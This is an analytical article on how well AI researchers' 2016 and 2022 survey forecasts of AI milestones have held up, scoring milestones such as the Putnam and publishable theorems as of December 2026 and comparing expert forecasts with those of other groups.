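Alexander replied by looking at milestones that nobody had publicly met when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and he and his fellow judges decided it met five of them. The respondents' median forecasts for these five were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years, about the same as for other hard problems. The survey's definition of feasible makes his comparison stronger, because if OpenAI could release ChatGPT within months, the five milestones were already feasible in summer 2022. The right answer was therefore zero years, as it was for poker, but respondents had no reason to find these questions strange.

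One of the five is sorting, which Stein-Perlman thought no language model could satisfy. The other four are enough for the argument, but a respondent who didn't foresee ChatGPT would get all four wrong, so they aren't independent failures. The 2016 forecasts also benefited from ChatGPT's release. Alexander credits ChatGPT with three of the six milestones that Levermore scored as met early. Alexander pointed out in his comment on the EA Forum that this makes it hard to argue that AI was predictable until mid-2022 and unpredictable afterwards.

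### A distance that sounds reasonable

Alexander's explanation for the difference between the surveys is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, rather than forecasting a date. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If six years sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the first group will look much better at forecasting than the second, although both reasoned the same way.

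He also points to an inconsistency in the 2016 answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* within 45 years, but every *occupation* only within 122 years. People with a worked-out view would presumably not give such different answers to two such similar questions.

To test his explanation, Alexander measured how far each milestone's 50% date moved between the surveys. The dates would have moved back six years if respondents always said a milestone was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The median shift was three years, which he took to mean that the truth was about halfway between these two cases.

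This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nine milestones had reached their 2016 50% dates by summer 2022, so anyone who believed that AI hadn't met them had to name a later date, however carefully they were forecasting. The median slip was 5.5 years for these nine and one year for the other 23. For eight of those 23, the median answer went from 10 years away to 5, so respondents did bring the milestone closer as time passed. They also moved some distant milestones to much earlier dates, such as the Putnam, which went from 2051 to 2027.

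The answers do look like rough guesses. In 2022, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly 5 or 10 years, compared with 19 in 2016. But people can round a real estimate to the nearest five years, so this doesn't show that they would give the same number whatever year they were asked.

### The 2019 and 2023 surveys

If respondents always placed milestones the same number of years ahead, a survey in 2019 should have found dates about three years later than in 2016. But when Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that year, with 296 researchers in the main forecasting sample, the 50% date was earlier than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones they compared. The 2019 survey asked when a lab would achieve the milestone and make it public, which should happen later than the milestone becoming feasible.

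The questions had also changed in another way, which may weaken this seemingly strong evidence against Alexander. The fixed-years question covered 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019, which may have led people to think of nearer dates. Tests of whether the forecasts had really changed gave conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. On the fixed-probabilities question, which used the same probabilities in both years, these people gave longer timelines in 2019 than in 2016.

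Zhang and colleagues scored the 2016 forecasts before Levermore did. They calculated that respondents expected 3.92 milestones to be met by 1 January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7, and counted two, poker and Atari, as met. This too was consistent with the forecasts, though the interval is so wide that few results would have fallen outside it.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, after ChatGPT, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace and colleagues report that forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier than in 2022 and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Compared with 2016, however, the forecasts in the repeat surveys were later for 15 of 18 milestones and earlier for three. (The paper gives the number of milestones in the 2016 survey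 as 18, but there were 32.) AI Impacts had kept every 2016 milestone on the list, whether or not it thought AI had already met it, so some of these later dates are for things that AI could already do.

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions in the surveys. They cited wide disagreement among respondents and large changes in answers after small changes in wording. Neither reason involves checking forecasts against events, which Levermore and Alexander had done. They added that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers remain among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

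## The milestones ten years after the survey

The survey turned ten in mid-2026, but nobody seems to have published a new scoring of its milestones, so the verdicts here are this reference's own. Levermore marked 22 of the 32 milestones as unmet in 2023. The verdicts on the two in mathematics are based on detailed results from 2025 and 2026, but most of the others are based on evidence from 2023 or earlier. For those milestones, "unclear" means that the question is open, not that labs have tried and failed.

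### What was due

Levermore wrote that another five years would give a good sense of how accurate the experts' 50% forecasts were. With his rounding, the fixed-probabilities medians give nine milestones a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, 19 a 50% chance, three a 10% chance, and only the Putnam less than 10%. Interpolating linearly between the experts' dates gives an expected total of about 18 feasible milestones.

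The fixed-years answers can now be checked too, without interpolation, because ten years was one of the dates in the question. The medians on AI Impacts' results page add up to only about 13 milestones. Levermore counted ten as met, and the two that count as newly met below bring the total to 12. If two of the unclear milestones have also been met, AI is ahead of the fixed-years total, but it would take six to match the total from the other version of the question.

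Strictly, the ten-year forecasts aren't due until mid-2027, because Levermore's method allows for the year a lab might need to build something that only became feasible in mid-2026. So a count made in December 2026 tests what was feasible by about the end of 2025, 9.5 years after the survey. The missing half-year matters a lot, because six of the nine dates at 90% and 15 of the 19 dates at 50% fall exactly ten years after the survey. Milestones that AI has already met can count now, but the others still have a few months left.

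### The Putnam

The experts' 50% date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam was 2051. AI got there about 25 years early.

On 6 December 2025, the startup Axiom had its theorem-proving system, AxiomProver, unofficially attempt that year's Putnam exam. A Putnam proctor sent the problems as each part began. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), it solved all 12 problems without human help, eight within the exam time. It solved the other four over the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. One of the 12 was a problem that almost all of Axiom's own mathematicians had failed to solve.

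MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that the best of the 4,335 human entrants scored 110 out of 120 and that the median score was 2. Each problem is worth ten points, so 12 correct proofs would beat the top student but eight would not. AxiomProver took 518 minutes on one proof, longer than the six hours allowed for the whole exam.

A strict judge could therefore say that this attempt fell short, but it seems safe to count the milestone as met. The milestone doesn't mention a time limit, and it only has to be feasible for one of the best-resourced labs within a year. A startup that had been working on its system for a few months came close even with the time limit.

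### Publishable theorems

The experts gave the other mathematics milestone an even later 50% date, 2066. To meet it, AI has to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, and it also has to come up with the theorems.

The quality of the results is no longer in doubt. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed them four days later. One of the papers proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that all the nontrivial ones have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to *What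 does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026).

"Routinely" also seems to fit. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, and mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try. The attempts took little computing time. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which would be about 32 hours per result even if every failure took as much as a success. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

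The evidence for "autonomously" is also good. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. However, only ten of the proofs come with their prompts, so outsiders can't see how much help the other prompts contain. A few weeks before the release, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". The work on the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of autonomy because a mathematician worked on it with the model.

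These results don't meet the remaining condition, which is about generating the theorems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that the problems came from OpenAI. The model must have formulated some statements along the way, such as lemmas, but people had chosen the questions, and choosing them may be a large part of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could also solve some of those problems once people knew which ones to try. He suggests that the barrier is often just asking the right question.

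Researchers are working on systems that generate theorems as well as prove them:

- *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that started with only the basic rules of propositional logic and found tens of thousands of theorems. Some of them helped a language model prove other statements, but this is a very simple part of logic, far from what top journals publish.
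- *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) includes instructions for an AI referee, which searches the literature and grades each conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new methods.
- *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) reviews earlier systems and finds that they aim to construct mathematical objects, not to choose problems with good taste.

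Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians should keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing, but this doesn't show that AI can't decide. A lab could probably have a model propose thousands of conjectures, prove what it can and keep the best, so the milestone may well be feasible already. Since Levermore counted only public achievements, the verdict is "not shown".

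### Verdicts on the 22 milestones

The table gives each milestone's chance of being feasible within ten years, first from the fixed-probabilities medians (with Levermore's rounding) and then from the fixed-years medians.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Verdict, December 2026 | Evidence or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 90% | 90% | Unclear | Must beat the best players on new levels |
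| StarCraft II | 90% | 70% | Unclear | Must beat the best players, using video |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 90% | 40% | Unclear | No game-specific knowledge allowed |
| Fold laundry | 90% | 55% | Unclear | Speed counts as well as quality |
| Telephone banking | 90% | 40% | Unclear | Includes unusual requests, without annoying customers more |
| High-school essay | 50% | 25% | Met | Levermore agreed in 2023 that the Bing chatbot could do it, though too late for his count |
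| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 50% | 50% | Unclear | Judges disagreed in 2023 |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 50% | 25% | Unclear | The object must be new to the system |
| Go with human-scale training | 50% | 10% | Unclear | Roughly 50,000 training games |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 50% | 30% | Unclear | No other material in the new language |
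| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 50% | Unclear | Must fool an expert listener |
| Random computer game after 10 minutes' play | 50% | 25% | Unclear | Includes difficult games of any kind |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 50% | Unclear | Agent57's 2020 result covers 57 games |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% | 57.5% | Unclear | No specialised robot hardware |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 50% | 30% | Unclear | On city streets, with two legs |
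| Top 40 song | 50% | 27.5% | Unclear | The system must produce the whole recording |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 50% | 60% | Unclear | Must fool experienced listeners |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 50% | 20% | Unclear | Must output the equations after exploring |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10% | 20% | Unclear | Only one document in both languages |
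| Best-selling novel or short story | 10% | 1% | Unclear | Sales depend on more than quality |
| Putnam competition | Below 10% | 5% | Met | Axiom, December 2025 |
| Find and prove publishable theorems | 10% | 5% | Not shown | OpenAI, October 2026, but people chose the problems |

A video of a robot at work would rarely settle any of the three robotics milestones. The laundry robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, so someone would have to time both. Assembling one LEGO model doesn't show that a robot can assemble every set. The 5 km race has the highest standard of the three, since the fastest men finish in under 13 minutes, running at more than 23 km an hour.

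Among the games, Angry Birds matters most for judging the experts because it is the only milestone they gave a 90% chance on both questions. For StarCraft, a new system would have to play from video and beat the very best players, neither of which AlphaStar did.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to learning an unfamiliar game in ten minutes. It consists of small, new games that come without instructions. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the milestone had been met, because the milestone covers any computer game, including ones that need quick reactions or take place in a detailed 3D world.

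The two song milestones are hard to judge for different reasons. A song can be good enough for the Top 40 and never get there, because chart success also depends on fame and marketing. A hit also wouldn't count unless the system had produced the complete song. Imitating an artist would be easier to test, by asking experienced listeners to pick out the real songs, but a company that published such a test with a living singer might be sued. Respondents to the fixed-years question thought the imitation was much more likely than the hit within ten years.

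### Is text still ahead of games and robotics?

In 2023, Levermore thought that AI was ahead of the experts' forecasts in text and coding and behind them in games and robotics. AI is still ahead in text and coding. Seven milestones consist of writing text or code: the three kinds of question answering, explaining game moves, writing Python code, writing an essay and writing a best-selling story. Linear interpolation between the experts' dates gives an expected total of between three and four of these by the ten-year mark, and AI has met six.

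Mathematics, which Levermore didn't mention, is now further ahead of the forecasts than either. AI met the Putnam milestone decades before its 50% date. It has also done most of what the theorem milestone requires, 40 years before that milestone's 50% date.

The second half is harder to test. The experts' dates imply that about five of the seven game milestones should be feasible by now, but only poker has clearly been met. About two robotics milestones should also be feasible, but none is confirmed. This fits Levermore's pattern, but labs' lack of interest and the age of the evidence may explain some of the gap.

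### Why a new Brier score would say little

Under Levermore's rounding rule, the 19 milestones at 50% would each add 0.25 to the total whatever happened. Only the other 13 could affect the score: nine at 90% and four at 10%, because he rounds the Putnam up. If $k$ of these 13 turn out against the experts, the score is

$$\frac{19(0.25)+13(0.01)+0.8k}{32}\approx 0.15+0.025k$$

The Putnam milestone already makes $k$ at least 1. Eight of the 13 milestones are still unsettled, so the final score could be from 0.18 to 0.38.

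Better rounding wouldn't help much, because for 15 of the 19 milestones the median really was 50% at exactly ten years. The fixed-years answers would make a better test, since only nine of them are 50%.

If the experts were well calibrated, about half of the 19 milestones they gave a 50% chance of happening within ten years should happen. AI has met seven, so two or three more would be about right. The nine milestones they gave a 90% chance are a tougher test. AI has met four of them, but not Angry Birds, StarCraft, Atari after 20 minutes' play, laundry or telephone banking. If the nine were independent and each had a 90% chance, the probability of missing three or more would be only about 5%.

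The Putnam result is weaker evidence against the forecasts than its date suggests. With three milestones at 10% and one slightly lower, the chance that at least one would happen was about one in three, assuming they were independent. The chance of two or more was only about 1 in 23, so the assessment depends heavily on whether the theorem milestone was also met. But both milestones are in mathematics, so a single unexpected advance could account for both.

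### How other forecasters have done

Levermore wanted several groups to forecast the same events so that he could compare the groups. Nobody can now do this fairly for the 2016 milestones, but some newer comparisons cover other questions.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several technical tests. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated performance on cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, actual 82%) and far underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (forecast $16 billion, actual $30.4 billion). They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

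Epoch AI's results also suggest that short-term accuracy may not help much in judging whose long-term view is right. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). Each group predicted the length of task, in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's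 Mythos model. The three medians are probably much closer to one another than to the final figure.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found larger differences over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The figures Todd gave in March 2025 for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 also underestimated progress.

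His ranking covers a period of very fast progress, which would favor any group that habitually expects more from AI. But a forecast could still overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a rapid rise to superintelligence. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.
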